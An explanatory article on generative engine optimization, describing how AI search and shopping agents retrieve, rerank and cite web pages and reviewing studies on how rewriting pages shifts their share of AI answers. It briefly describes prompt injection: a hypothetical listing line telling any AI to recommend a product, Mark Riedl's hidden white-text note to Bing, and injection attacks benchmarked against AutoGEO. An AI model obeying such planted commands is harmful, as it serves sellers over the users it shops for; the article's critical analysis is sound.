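# Web content written to steer AI agents, and the competition for their attention

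## How AI agents read the web and why sellers write for them

Web content written to steer AI agents is text that companies publish for software, rather than people, to find and act on. An agent here means an AI system that takes steps for a user, such as searching, comparing products, calling other programs or buying. A generative engine, such as Perplexity, ChatGPT's web search or Google's AI Overviews, is a search service that fetches pages and writes an answer from them, usually with citations. Marketers use the term generative engine optimization, or GEO, for changing content so that these engines fetch, cite or recommend it more often. Much of this is ordinary publishing, such as stating a price, putting a date on a product test or allowing crawlers to read a site. Some of it is sales copy written for machines, which in extreme cases becomes deceptive.

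People still use AI much more to look for products than to buy them. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reported that the payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe's total for the same days a year earlier was $40 billion.

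Sellers have begun writing for agents anyway. In a Gartner survey summarized in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), 61% of senior marketing leaders had adapted content to make it easier for machines to interpret, and 39% had tailored product information, pricing or offers to machine decisions. This can increase sales even if agents never complete a purchase, because their recommendations send shoppers to sellers' sites. Digiday also reports Adobe figures showing that shoppers who came to US retail sites from AI tools in September 2026 converted 90% better than other visitors. However, such shoppers make up less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to a Bain analysis cited in Infobae's *Los asistentes de IA que pagan por el usuario* (2026).

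### From a request to a purchase

When a user tells ChatGPT to buy headphones under $150, the system first has to determine whether to search the web. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says it may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a critical survey of 45 studies, cites an experiment by Schulte and colleagues in which 57.8% of repeated ChatGPT runs never activated web search. The experiment used only a few Swiss queries, and the rate will not carry over to shopping, where prices and stock change daily. Without a search, the model answers from what it learned in training, so nothing a seller published last week can affect the answer.

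If the system does search, it rarely uses the words the user typed. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT typically rewrites a request into one or more targeted queries, looks at the first results and may then send narrower queries, and it may add what it remembers about the user. Google's May guide for website owners describes the same technique and calls it query fan-out (Google, 2026). The headphones request might become a search for the best over-ear headphones under $150, then a search for reviews of one model. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Peec AI, a company that sells GEO measurement, collected 5 million such queries in April 2026. Peec AI found an average of 2.1 queries per ChatGPT prompt, with the word "best" added to about 15% of them. This gives companies one reason to publish "best headphones" lists with their own product at the top.

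The next step is retrieval, which picks candidate pages for each query. A page's wording matters only if the page is eligible. Google requires that the page be in its search index and qualify to appear with a snippet. OpenAI requires that the site admit its search crawler, and even then does not guarantee placement. Merchants can also submit products to OpenAI directly through a feed, a structured file of products and prices. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) names Target, Best Buy and Wayfair among the retailers that have connected their catalogues. With a $150 limit in the request, the price field in that feed may be the most consequential thing a seller writes. A pair that now costs $139 could lose its place because the feed still shows $159.

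Reranking then orders the candidates before the model reads any of them, and the top-ranked ones go into the context, the text the model works from when it writes an answer or makes a choice. The model may not read a whole page. In OpenAI's web search tool for developers, searching the web, opening a page and searching within a page are separate actions, so the model can skip a page in the results or look up a single detail in it. According to Google, browser agents, which operate a website much as a visitor would, may instead work from screenshots, the page's underlying code and the labels meant for screen readers.

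According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT compares and selects products using structured data such as price and description, other third-party content, safety policies, and responses the model generated before considering any new search results. It gives more weight to price when the user states a budget. Shoppers may never see the seller's wording, because ChatGPT can shorten titles and descriptions and add its own labels. A label such as "Budget-friendly" might reflect how often reviewers mention good value. Once the user picks a product, ChatGPT ranks the shops that sell it by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the shop is the maker or primary seller.

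Agents also choose products without knowing everything relevant about the buyer's needs. Infobae reports that when Visa had 22 personal agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair dryer, with 15 attempts each, only 57% of the attempts ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents failed to ask for basic facts, such as whether the television was for gaming. An agent that doesn't ask whether headphones are for running or for the office has to guess, and a seller can guide that guess by calling them "perfect for commuters" in the listing.

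A person usually still approves the purchase. In March 2026 OpenAI retreated from its first in-chat checkout and let merchants use their own. On 13 November it launched ChatGPT Wallet for a limited group of US subscribers. The agent pays, but only after the user has reviewed the items, the amount and the card and confirmed the purchase (Medianews, *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, 2026). So a user buying headphones approves one pair from a shortlist that software drew up.

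A seller's text can act on this path at three points. It can help the engine fetch the page, supply material that the model uses in its answer, and influence the choice between products already being compared. Success at one point does not carry over to the next. According to Rijo, the consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan examined 27 ChatGPT conversations in July 2026 and found that the engine cited only 3.1% of the 3,554 pages it retrieved. In 21 of those conversations, ChatGPT's first search included a brand that the user had not typed. Brands named in the search queries reached the answer 68.9% of the time, against 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the retrieved pages. The model named the first group before it had fetched anything, so the pages did not cause the gap. The sample is small, but it suggests that a newcomer's listing, even a well-written one, starts at a disadvantage to a brand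 the model already knows. In Martinez's formulation, a page's chance of being cited is the product of its chances at each step, so persuasive text does not help a page that has failed at an earlier step.

### From search engine optimization to GEO

Sellers wrote for search engines long before there were AI agents. Early search engines scored a page by the keywords it contained. Google's PageRank algorithm then ranked a page higher when many important pages linked to it. Raising a page's position in such rankings is called search engine optimization, or SEO, and it became a multibillion-dollar industry. SEO has largely consisted of finding out which signal the engine measured and manufacturing more of it. Spammers first hid irrelevant keywords in their pages, then built link farms, networks of sites that existed to link to one another. Honest writers adapted too, and a rumour that Google rewarded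 time spent on a page may be why online recipes open with pages of reminiscence.

That last example comes from *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization*, an essay that the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Judith Donath published in April 2024. They forecast that SEO would turn into "LLMO", large-language-model optimization. Companies would want chatbots to feature their brands, but only in favourable contexts, and politicians would want their agendas presented to suit each audience. Both would hire specialists to do this. Schneier and Donath also expected AI-written sites, tuned for the models, to crowd out good writing. Such specialists now exist, but they mostly use other names for the work. The term GEO comes from a November 2023 paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and five co-authors, who rewrote pages that a model had already been given and measured how the pages' share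 of its answer changed. "Answer engine optimization", or AEO, is a common synonym. Rijo notes that by April 2026 the software company HubSpot was selling an AEO tool for $50 a month.

Sellers use GEO for the same purpose as SEO, which is to be the source that a searcher ends up with. But instead of competing for a position in a list that a person will read and judge, they compete for inclusion in an answer that may give the searcher enough information without a click. Schneier and Donath observe that Google's ranking "cannot read" and relies on proxies such as links and keywords. A language model processes the sentences themselves. SEO required one skill to rank well and another to persuade the customer who clicked, but with an agent, the same product description may have to do both.

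People disagree about how much of this is new. Google, the largest engine operator, says very little is. It tells website owners that its AI features draw on its ordinary search ranking, that SEO practice still applies, and that they need not rewrite pages for AI, split them into small pieces or add special files for models. But Google has an interest in discouraging people from gaming its results, and it speaks only for its own products. Even in those products, a good search ranking does not translate directly into citations. An audit by Kirsten and colleagues, which Martinez reviews, found that 53% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear in Google's ordinary top ten. Fan-out may explain part of this, since the engine also gathers pages for queries the user never entered.

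### What agent attention can mean

Attention was scarce on the human web because nobody has time to compare every pair of headphones on sale. A machine can get through thousands of pages, so sellers now compete mainly for places in the engine's context and in its answer. The engine puts a limited number of pages into the context, and the answer has room for a few of those. Semrush, a marketing software company, counted 15.4 sources per ChatGPT response and 3.3 per Gemini response across 126 million US prompts, according to Rijo. The user in the example also wants only one pair of headphones. Martinez describes GEO as redistributing attention, which is true of the measures that divide an answer into shares, because one source can only gain share if others lose it.

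Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) named this competition the "agent attention economy" in *Agentic Web*. Their argument starts with tools and services rather than web pages. Common standards now let providers list what they offer in directories that any agent can consult. As those directories fill up, agents have to filter the listings, and providers compete to be selected as websites once competed for clicks. They think it reasonable to expect advertising built for agents, with recommendation engines, referral networks and possibly auctions for rank.

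Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, reach a different conclusion about the same technology. They argue that advertising matters today because there are more products than people have time to consider. Assistants that can deal with millions of businesses would make attention "a less constrained resource". Outcomes would then depend on the algorithm that matches assistants to businesses, and the scarce input would be high-quality human feedback about which services are good. Firms would compete on price and service to win early users, whose feedback would attract more. They call this a "preference economy".

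The disagreement is partly about what "attention" means. Rothschild and colleagues mean the capacity to consider options, which machines have in abundance, while Yang and colleagues mean selection, which stays scarce however fast the agent reads. Both can be right, and the main question is who controls discovery. Rothschild and colleagues think paid ranking is "very likely" where strong intermediaries stand between assistants and sellers, and less important on an open web where any agent can deal with any other. Late 2026 looks more like the market with strong intermediaries. OpenAI gathers merchants' catalogues into its own product search. Infobae reports that Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent Muse in September, while Walmart admitted it but limited the data Meta could see. Paid ranking is not yet universal, however, as OpenAI states that ChatGPT's product results are not ads and that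 ads appear separately.

*Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) also points out a practical difficulty with advertising to agents. A sponsored slot works by catching a person's eye, so it loses its effect when no person sees the list. Payment would have to work through things an agent can process, such as structured attributes or service guarantees, and paid influence would then be hard to tell from real quality. The same paper argues that delegation works best where preferences are explicit and outcomes are easy to check. Headphones meet those conditions only in part. An agent can verify that a pair costs $139, but it depends on what other people have written to judge comfort and sound, so sellers' copy and reviews have the most room to sway it on those qualities. If feedback does become the scarce resource, people will fake that too. Google already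 warns site owners against seeking inauthentic "mentions" across the web.

### Telling optimization from manipulation

Honest clarifications and deceptive edits both change the text that a model reads, so the technique alone cannot distinguish them. Martinez proposes four tests, all of which an edit must pass. For example, a maker might list a product as "Over-ear headphones, $139, great sound, long battery life", having measured 31 hours of battery life with noise cancelling off and 22 hours with it on. In an honest edit, the maker would add both figures and link to its published test. In a dishonest edit, it would claim 40 hours, cite an award that no laboratory gave, present the listing as an independent review, invent a fault in a rival's hinge and add a line telling any AI system to recommend the product.

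| Test | Honest edit | Dishonest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved: do the facts and their qualifications stay true? | Passes: each figure keeps its condition | Fails: 31 hours becomes 40 and the condition disappears |
| Evidence authentic: can someone verify the statistics, reviews and references? | Passes: the test is there to check | Fails: the award does not exist |
| No commands to the model: does the text inform rather than instruct? | Passes: it only describes the product | Fails: it tells the system what to recommend |
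| Interest disclosed, rivals treated fairly? | Passes: the maker presents the figures as its own | Fails: it hides the seller and disparages a competitor falsely |

The third test identifies prompt injection, which is text in a page that gives the model commands instead of informing it. Schneier and Donath's essay describes an early, harmless case. The computer scientist Mark Riedl put a note to Bing on his website in white letters on a white background, and Bing's chatbot soon described him as a time travel expert. Such injection works without retraining the model, because the command only has to be in the context when the model answers, although the essay explains it as manipulation of training data. Most of the dishonest listing is not prompt injection. The false battery life, the imaginary award and the slur on the rival contain no command, so a filter that looked only for commands would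 let them through.

Real edits are seldom so clear-cut. A seller who quotes the 31 hours without the condition has written nothing false but still fails the test on meaning. The tests also apply to only one document at a time, so a shop could publish two hundred truthful, signed pages, one for every phrasing an engine might search for, and each would pass all four. Google treats that as spam if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses.

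## How rewriting a page changes its share of an AI answer

The first GEO experiment measured how much of an answer a page can supply once an engine has fetched it. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) assembled GEO-Bench, a benchmark of 10,000 queries ranging from real Bing and Google searches to Oxford essay questions. For each query, they saved the text of the top five Google results. GPT-3.5 then wrote an answer from those pages, instructed to put a citation after every sentence.

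Next they picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it, and generated the answer again with the other four pages unchanged. They tried nine kinds of rewrite. Five changed the wording, using a more authoritative tone, simpler language, smoother prose, rarer words or more technical terms. The other four added statistics, quotations, references to sources, or keywords from the query. The published scores cover 1,000 test queries.

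### Position-adjusted word count

An engine may cite a page in one sentence or in six, at the top of the answer or at the end. The experiment's main measure, position-adjusted word count, credits a source with the words in the sentences that cite it and gives later sentences less weight:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(c, r) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_c} |s| \, e^{-\mathrm{pos}(s)/n}}{\sum_{s \in S_r} |s|}$$

Here *c* is the source and *r* is the answer. *S_c* is the set of sentences that cite the source, *S_r* is the set of all sentences in the answer, |*s*| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(*s*) is its position in the answer and *n* is the number of sentences. If a sentence cites two sources, each gets credit for half the words. The researchers then scale the results so that all the sources' shares add up to 100%.

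Suppose an engine recommends headphones in three sentences of 20 words each. The first sentence cites a magazine review, the second cites a retailer's buying guide, and the third cites both the guide and the maker's page. The weights for the three positions are 0.717, 0.513 and 0.368.

| Source | Words credited | Weighted words | Share of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine review | 20 | 20 × 0.717 = 14.3 | 44.8% |
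| Buying guide | 20 + 10 | 20 × 0.513 + 10 × 0.368 = 13.9 | 43.6% |
| Maker's page | 10 | 10 × 0.368 = 3.7 | 11.5% |

The guide supplies more words than the review but gets a slightly smaller share because its words come later. If the maker adds its battery test to its page, and the engine then cites the maker alone in the third sentence, the maker's share doubles to 23.0% and the guide's falls to 32.1%. The maker could advertise a 100% gain in visibility, although the answer is no longer than before and the 11.5 percentage points it gained came from the guide.

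The decay in the formula is an assumption that Aggarwal and colleagues based on studies of how clicks decline further down a page of search results. Martinez points out that they did not test it on people reading AI answers. Their second measure, "subjective impression", used GPT-3.5 to score each citation on seven qualities, such as relevance, influence on the answer and how likely a user would be to click.

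### What a 40% gain means

Before rewriting, the chosen page had an average position-adjusted share of 19.3%, close to the 20% that an even split among five pages would give. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, the best result of the nine methods. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, smoother prose to 24.7%, and references to 24.6%. An authoritative tone raised it only to 21.3%. Keyword stuffing, an old SEO technique, lowered the share to 17.7%, although it made no difference in a second set of results in the paper's appendix.

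The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is 7.9 percentage points, or 41% of the starting share. The claim that GEO can raise visibility "by up to 40%" comes from this result. Martinez complains that marketers often turn it into a promise that pages will rank highly in ChatGPT. The experiment could not have shown that, because every page was already among the five given to the model, and nobody measured clicks or sales. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried their rewrites on Perplexity, where adding quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%. But that trial covered only 200 examples, and according to Martinez the researchers uploaded the pages as files, so it didn't test whether Perplexity would find them.

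The usual test still uses a fixed set of pages. Ramakrishna and Andreopoulos (2026), in *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization*, call this the standard protocol because it separates the effect of an edit from changes in what the engine retrieves. Their own method adds facts that a page's topic implies but the page omits. It raised the objective scores by up to 15.9%, and pages gained citations nearly twice as often as they lost them. A seller who uses such a method can therefore lose citations even in this favourable setting. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) notes that some newer benchmarks, such as SAGEO Arena, also require the rewritten page to pass retrieval.

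When Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages at once, the effects were very uneven. Adding references raised the share of the page Google had ranked fifth by 115.1% and lowered the share of the page ranked first by 30.3%. Adding quotations raised the fifth page's share by 99.7% and lowered the first page's by 22.9%. The researchers see this as good news for small publishers, who can edit a page more easily than they can collect links from other sites. However, each percentage is relative to the page's own starting share, so a page with a small share can double it by taking a few points from a page with a large one.

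In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) counted citations, which, unlike shares, could in principle rise for everyone. They let a GPT-5.4 agent run its own web searches on everyday questions and saved everything it read. They then found 113 pairs of retrieved pages that supported the same fact. A model rewrote one page of each pair twice, once as continuous prose and once with headings, short paragraphs and lists or a table, keeping the facts the same. The agent then wrote its final answer again, with the rest of the saved record unchanged.

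The agent cited the structured version 0.50 more times per answer than the prose version, which it cited roughly 2.7 times. The total number of citations did not rise, which suggests that other sources in the answer lost some. But the rival page in the pair lost almost none, and the estimate of the total is too noisy to show which sources did. Structure had no clear effect on whether the agent cited the page at all. It mainly increased the number of citations to pages that the agent was already using.

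### What makes an engine cite a page

Making a page more relevant to the question is the best-supported way to increase its influence on an AI answer. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, along with one web passage arguing yes and one arguing no. They recorded which passage the model's answer agreed with, then repeated the test with the order reversed. Models sided with a passage substantially more often when a sentence was added at the start saying that the text was about the question. Scientific references and a confident tone had little effect or a slightly negative one.

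That result may not conflict with the gains Aggarwal and colleagues found from adding references, because the two studies measured different outcomes. Wan and colleagues recorded which side the model took, while Aggarwal and colleagues counted the words the engine attributed to a page. Adding a clear, sourced figure to a page may give the engine another sentence to cite without changing its conclusion. For example, an answer might cite the headphone maker's battery test but still recommend a rival's headphones.

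Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) ran the largest controlled comparison in *What Gets Cited*, with 252,000 trials on six models. They took 100 product reviews and replaced the brand names with invented ones so that brand recognition could not affect the results. In each trial, a model saw two versions of a review that differed in one of 18 factors, and the researchers recorded which version it cited first. They tested each pair in both orders, except when the factor was position.

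The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the model cites each version first equally often, and a ratio of 9 means it cites the stronger version first nine times out of ten. Above 10,000, the model cites the stronger version first almost every time, and the exact number means little. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates across the six models. Some of these estimates come with warnings that the statistical fit was unstable.

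| Stronger version | Lowest odds ratio | Highest odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses the product asked about, not an unrelated one | 221 | over 10,000 |
| Stands first in the list | 1,795 | over 10,000 |
| Carries a 2026 date instead of a 2019 date | 14.4 | over 10,000 |
| Gives technical specifications | 8.6 | over 10,000 |
| States a price | 6.3 | over 10,000 |
| Supports its claims with tests or certificates | 2.1 | over 10,000 |
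| Uses organized sections instead of dense paragraphs | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Vishwakarma and colleagues call topic, position, date and price "gatekeepers" and put all four above 100 in every model. Their figures support that only for topic and position. In the model least sensitive to price, the version with a price came first about 86% of the time, which is a large effect, but a page without a price can still come first. The topic result is also less informative than its size suggests, because the losing page was about a different product.

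Position probably matters less when the pages differ in other ways. In Vishwakarma's position test, the two texts were nearly interchangeable, so the order could act as a tiebreaker. In the agent searches that Selvam and Ghosh saved, the agent cited 85.1% of the pages it first saw in first place and 42.8% of those it first saw in fifth. This 42.3-point gap is a poor guide to what a page would gain by moving up, because search engines put better pages higher, which could produce such a gap even if the agent ignored order. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped the two pages in a pair and changed nothing else, the higher place added only 7.9 points, and in a separate check it added none. These results are not strictly comparable with the 42.3-point gap, because a swap often moves a page by less than four places.

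Prices, dates and specifications are more useful to a seller, who can add them without changing the product. Vishwakarma and colleagues at Sprinklr, which sells marketing and customer-service software, list updated timestamps among their "quick wins". But the headphone maker could just as easily put 2026 on a battery test from 2019 and get the benefit of freshness without running a new test.

Removing brand names also removed the effect of any information the models already held about those brands. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) followed live engines' answers to commercial questions for 90 days, including 396,188 citations in the US home internet market. It found that citation depended partly on this stored information, which a publisher can neither see nor edit. In a second market, made up of small software vendors that the models had little information about, a brand held a stable position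 only when search found evidence about it. So the wording of available pages may matter more for an obscure headphone maker than for a famous one, provided the engine finds those pages.

### Optimizers that learn what an engine prefers

The nine rewrites of 2023 were guesses about what a model might like. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, built a system called AutoGEO that derives its rules from an engine's past answers. It works in six steps:

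1. The engine answers thousands of training queries, each from five pages, and the system calculates every page's share of the answer.
2. For each query, the system takes the two pages with the largest difference in share and asks a language model to explain the difference.
3. A second prompt condenses each explanation into short insights.
4. A model merges tens of thousands of insights, batch by batch, into a list of candidate rules.
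5. Another prompt removes rules that are vague or seem unrelated to the engine's preferences.
6. A model rewrites new pages to follow the remaining rules, and the engine answers again so that the researchers can compare the shares.

Many of the rules resemble ordinary editorial advice, such as covering a topic comprehensively. For research questions, the system also learned to explain causes and mechanisms, and for shopping questions it learned to give step-by-step instructions or clear recommendations. Subject matter affected the rules more than the choice of engine did. The rule lists for Gemini, GPT and Claude overlapped by 79% to 84% on the same research questions, but Gemini's shopping rules overlapped by only 35% to 40% with its rules for the two general sets of questions.

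On GEO-Bench, with a small Gemini model as the engine, the rules raised a page's average position-adjusted share from 19.4% to 34.9%. The best of the 2023 rewrites, which made the prose smoother, reached 23.7%. On shopping queries, the rules raised the share from 18.3% to 34.1%. On research questions, two prompt injection attacks reached about 31%, compared with 43.8% for AutoGEO, so a seller had little to gain from hidden commands in this setting. Wu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to do the rewriting at less than 1% of the cost, which is cheap enough for a shop to run on its whole catalogue, but it reached only 27.1% on GEO-Bench.

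Wu and colleagues describe AutoGEO as "cooperative" because it raises a page's share of the answer while preserving the engine's usefulness. They checked whether answers covered the key points, were faithful to their sources, and were clear and insightful. With Gemini and research questions, most of these scores held steady or improved slightly. The claim holds less well for Claude, where precision, one of the two faithfulness scores, fell from 96.5% to 85.0% on the same questions and from 83.5% to 78.8% on GEO-Bench. The scores also measure only the answers, so they would not show whether a page made longer to be "comprehensive" had become less useful to someone who clicks through.

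Bagga, Farias and Korkotashvili (2025) took a similar approach to product listings in *E-GEO*. They compared fifteen hand-written rewriting instructions with instructions that an algorithm had improved by trial and error, using seven rewriting models and five engines. The improved instructions did significantly better. They also became similar even when the algorithm started from very different instructions, which Bagga and colleagues take as evidence of a common strategy that works across products. If they are right, a seller's advantage may not last long, because a rival using the same algorithm would get much the same text.

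*From Experience to Skill* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes MAGEO, a system that reuses successful edits. It divides the work among four AI agents. One profiles the engine's preferences, one plans the revision, one writes several versions, and one predicts how each version will score and rejects any that strays too far from the original meaning. MAGEO stores successful edits in a "Skill Bank", labelled by engine and type of question, which the planning agent checks before starting on the next page.

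MAGEO scored 4.52 on its own benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the engine, on a word-based measure of visibility that gives an unedited page 1.00. The best of the 2023 rewrites scored 1.33. Without the Skill Bank, which holds its stored experience, MAGEO scored 1.41, so almost all of its advantage over the 2023 rewrites depended on that experience. MAGEO used about four times as much model text per query as an ordinary answer. Scores peaked around the fifth revision, and further editing could make the text slightly less faithful.

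The two Wu teams also reran the 2023 rewrites on GEO-Bench queries with newer engines, so we can see how well the original advice still works. The table shows the change in word-based visibility relative to an unedited page, calculated from the scores in the three papers.

| Rewrite | GPT-3.5 (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (AutoGEO) | GPT-5.2 (MAGEO) | Gemini 3 Pro (MAGEO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
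| Add quotations | +43% | +18% | +29% | +54% |
| Add references | +28% | +12% | +65% | +14% |
| Add statistics | +33% | +6% | −2% | +19% |
| Smooth the prose | +29% | +24% | −12% | −22% |
| Add keywords | −9% | −4% | −16% | +27% |

The teams did not use identical pages or measures, so small differences between columns mean little. Only quotations and references helped on all four engines. Smoother prose clearly helped in earlier tests but clearly hurt in later ones, possibly because newer models handle clumsy writing better. Keywords, which the 2023 paper dismissed, helped on Gemini 3 Pro. This fits Martinez's conclusion that rules of thumb transfer poorly between settings.

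The two rewrites that held up best are also easy to fake. Martinez notes that the 2023 experiment did not strongly check whether added material was true. In one example, the rewriting model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to a page about robots and jobs without giving a source, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. If the model invented the number, the edit fails the test of authentic evidence despite the gain in visibility.

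### When models write, answer and judge

Much of this evidence comes from language models scoring the output of language models. In the 2023 experiment, a language model rewrote the page, and GPT-3.5 both wrote the answer and scored the subjective impression. MAGEO's benchmark uses queries written by Gemini 3 Pro, which is also one of the engines it tests. MAGEO also chooses its edits by predicting the same combined score that is later used to evaluate them. A good result could therefore mean that the page has improved, or only that language models are biased toward text written by language models.

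The objection has less force where researchers count. The main results of Aggarwal and colleagues and of Vishwakarma and colleagues come from adding up the words in a sentence or checking which link comes first, so they do not depend on a model's judgment. But a count does not show why the rewritten page did better. Most of these tests compare a model's rewrite with an original that the model did not touch, so they cannot separate the effect of an added quotation from that of the model's general polish. Selvam and Ghosh avoided this problem by comparing two rewrites, both by a model.

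When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a passage was on a scale of 1 to 5, the ratings had little to do with which passages actually swayed them. This is direct evidence that models are poor judges of what sways them. It makes scores based on a model's impression less reliable, and it casts doubt on the second step of AutoGEO, in which a model explains why an engine favoured a page. AutoGEO tests the resulting rules on new pages, so a rule that raises a page's share is useful to a seller even if the explanation behind it is wrong. But the rule isn't a reliable account of how the engine chooses.

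Three of the studies had people check part of the work:

- For Vishwakarma and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the paired reviews, and the three authors inspected 300 of the 1,440 scenarios. They found no leaked brand names or unintended differences.
- For Selvam and Ghosh, a human reviewer who could not see the results confirmed that both pages supported the same fact in 103 of the 113 pairs. Leaving out the other ten made the main effects slightly stronger.
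- For MAGEO, three people with a background in language technology rated 100 answers. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the model judge's, and in a separate comparison of 50 pairs of answers the judge agreed with people 81.5% of the time.

The MAGEO check is the only one of the three that tests a model's scores against human opinion, and it supports using those scores for averages over many answers. It gives weaker support for judging a single page, because the model's verdict would differ from people's in almost one comparison in five. The engines' answers also vary. When Selvam and Ghosh generated answers twice from the same material, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. If a headphone maker edits a page, asks an engine once and finds the page newly cited, the change may therefore be due to chance. None of the three checks measured whether people found the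 rewritten page more useful than the original.

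## Whether rewriting still works when the page must first be found

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers put the page in front of the model themselves. A live engine first has to run a search and then find the page among many others. Written out in full, Martinez's product of a page's chances at each step has three factors:

$$\Pr(\text{cited}) = \Pr(\text{search}) \times \Pr(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{search}) \times \Pr(\text{cited} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

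The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the chance that the engine searches the web instead of answering from memory. The second is the chance that the page gets through retrieval and reranking into the context, and the third is the chance that the engine cites it once it is there. An experiment with a fixed set of pages sets the first two factors to 100% and measures only the third.

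Suppose an engine searches the web for 80% of the questions that headphone buyers ask. A headphone maker's page enters the engine's context in half of those searches, and the engine then cites it 20% of the time. Rewriting the page raises that citation rate by 40%, to 28%.

| | Engine searches | Page reaches the context | Engine then cites it | Chance of a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 80% | 50% | 20% | 8.0% |
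| After, if retrieval stays the same | 80% | 50% | 28% | 11.2% |
| After, if retrieval falls by 29% | 80% | 35.7% | 28% | 8.0% |

In the founding GEO experiment, rewriting raised a page's share of the answer by 40%, which is different from raising its chance of a citation. If the new wording makes the page harder to find, a fall of about 29% in its chance of reaching the context cancels the whole gain, because 1 divided by 1.4 is about 0.71. The arithmetic is the same for both measures, since a page that never reaches the context has a share of zero.

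### A test that includes the search

In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a small search engine to measure such losses. They took 2,700 queries from nine domains, including finance, medicine and shopping, and collected up to 100 Google results for each. After cleaning, 171,003 pages remained. They also kept each page's structural fields, which earlier benchmarks had discarded. These fields are the title, the headings, the meta description (a summary meant for search results) and schema markup, which labels facts, such as a price, so that machines can read them.

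For each query, BM25, a standard word-matching formula, retrieved 100 passages. A reranking model kept the best ten, and GPT-5-mini wrote an answer from them with citations. Kim and colleagues then picked a page that had reached the final ten, had a model rewrite it without seeing the query, put it back in the collection and ran the query again. They tried ten rewriting methods: eight from the 2023 paper, one that combined those eight, and AutoGEO. The last column of the table is the citation rate divided by the proportion of pages in the top ten.

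| What the rewrite changed | In top 20 after retrieval | In top 10 after reranking | Cited | Cited, if in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Body text, average of ten methods | 53% | 84% | 47% | 56% |
| Body text, AutoGEO alone | 37% | 58% | 39% | 67% |
| Structural fields, average of ten methods | 71% | 83% | 52% | 63% |
| Both, average of ten methods | 67% | 75% | 48% | 64% |

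Rewriting only the body text, the usual subject of GEO research, cut presence in the top 20 by about 9%, presence in the reranked top ten by 16% and citations by 6%. Adding quotations, the best of the 2023 rewrites, cut citations by 7%. The last column suggests why rewriting looks better in fixed-page experiments. Rewritten pages that stayed in the top ten were cited 12% more often than unedited ones, but a 19% increase was needed to make up for the pages that dropped out. With AutoGEO, the remaining pages were cited 34% more often, but the increase needed was 72%. Some of these gains may be spurious, because the pages that stayed in the top ten after a rewrite were probably the best matches to begin with.

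The design may also make rewriting look less effective than it is. Every test page started in the top ten, so a rewrite could push a page out but could not bring one in, as it might have for a real page in fifteenth place. Comparisons between the methods are more reliable, since this limit applied to all of them. Kim and colleagues also recorded only whether and in what order the engine cited a page, so they would count fewer but longer citations as a loss.

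### Why pages dropped out

BM25 ranks pages higher when they share words with the query, and some rewrites removed those words. One changed "eating" to "alimentary routines", a phrase few people search for. AutoGEO made pages much longer, so the matching words made up a smaller part of the text, and its pages fell by an average of 22 places at retrieval.

These losses depend heavily on the retriever. When Kim and colleagues used one that compares meanings instead of matching words, the average loss in the top 20 shrank from 9% to 2%, and AutoGEO's from 36% to 2%. They report only first-stage results for that retriever, so the effect on citations is unknown. Keeping BM25 but changing the reranker made the losses slightly larger. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the answers doubled the average fall in citations, to 12%.

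The losses at reranking had other causes. The leading candidates were so close in relevance that small changes altered their order, and 5.8% of the test pages fell from tenth place to eleventh, which left them out of the context. In the cases Kim and colleagues examined, pages rose when the answer came early and fell when a rewrite moved it further down or broadened the subject. If the headphone maker opened its battery page with a history of noise cancelling, the page could lose its place even if every figure stayed the same.

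Structural fields (the title, description, headings and markup) helped most at retrieval. Rewriting them alone raised presence in the top 20 by 22%, because a short field can hold many of the words people search for. In one case the title "Panel Clarifies Advice" became "IOM Panel Clarifies Vitamin D Guidance". But the test engine scored each of these four fields separately and gave each the same weight as the body passage. Real engines weight fields differently, so the benefit could be much smaller there.

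The advantage did not last through reranking. On average, these pages fell half as many places as pages with rewritten body text, but they dropped out of the top ten about as often. Citations rose by only 2% on average. Titles and descriptions helped the engine find a page, but when it had to give the exact words behind each citation, most came from the body text. Rewriting the titles, descriptions and body text with the same method did not combine the advantages, and citations fell by 5%.

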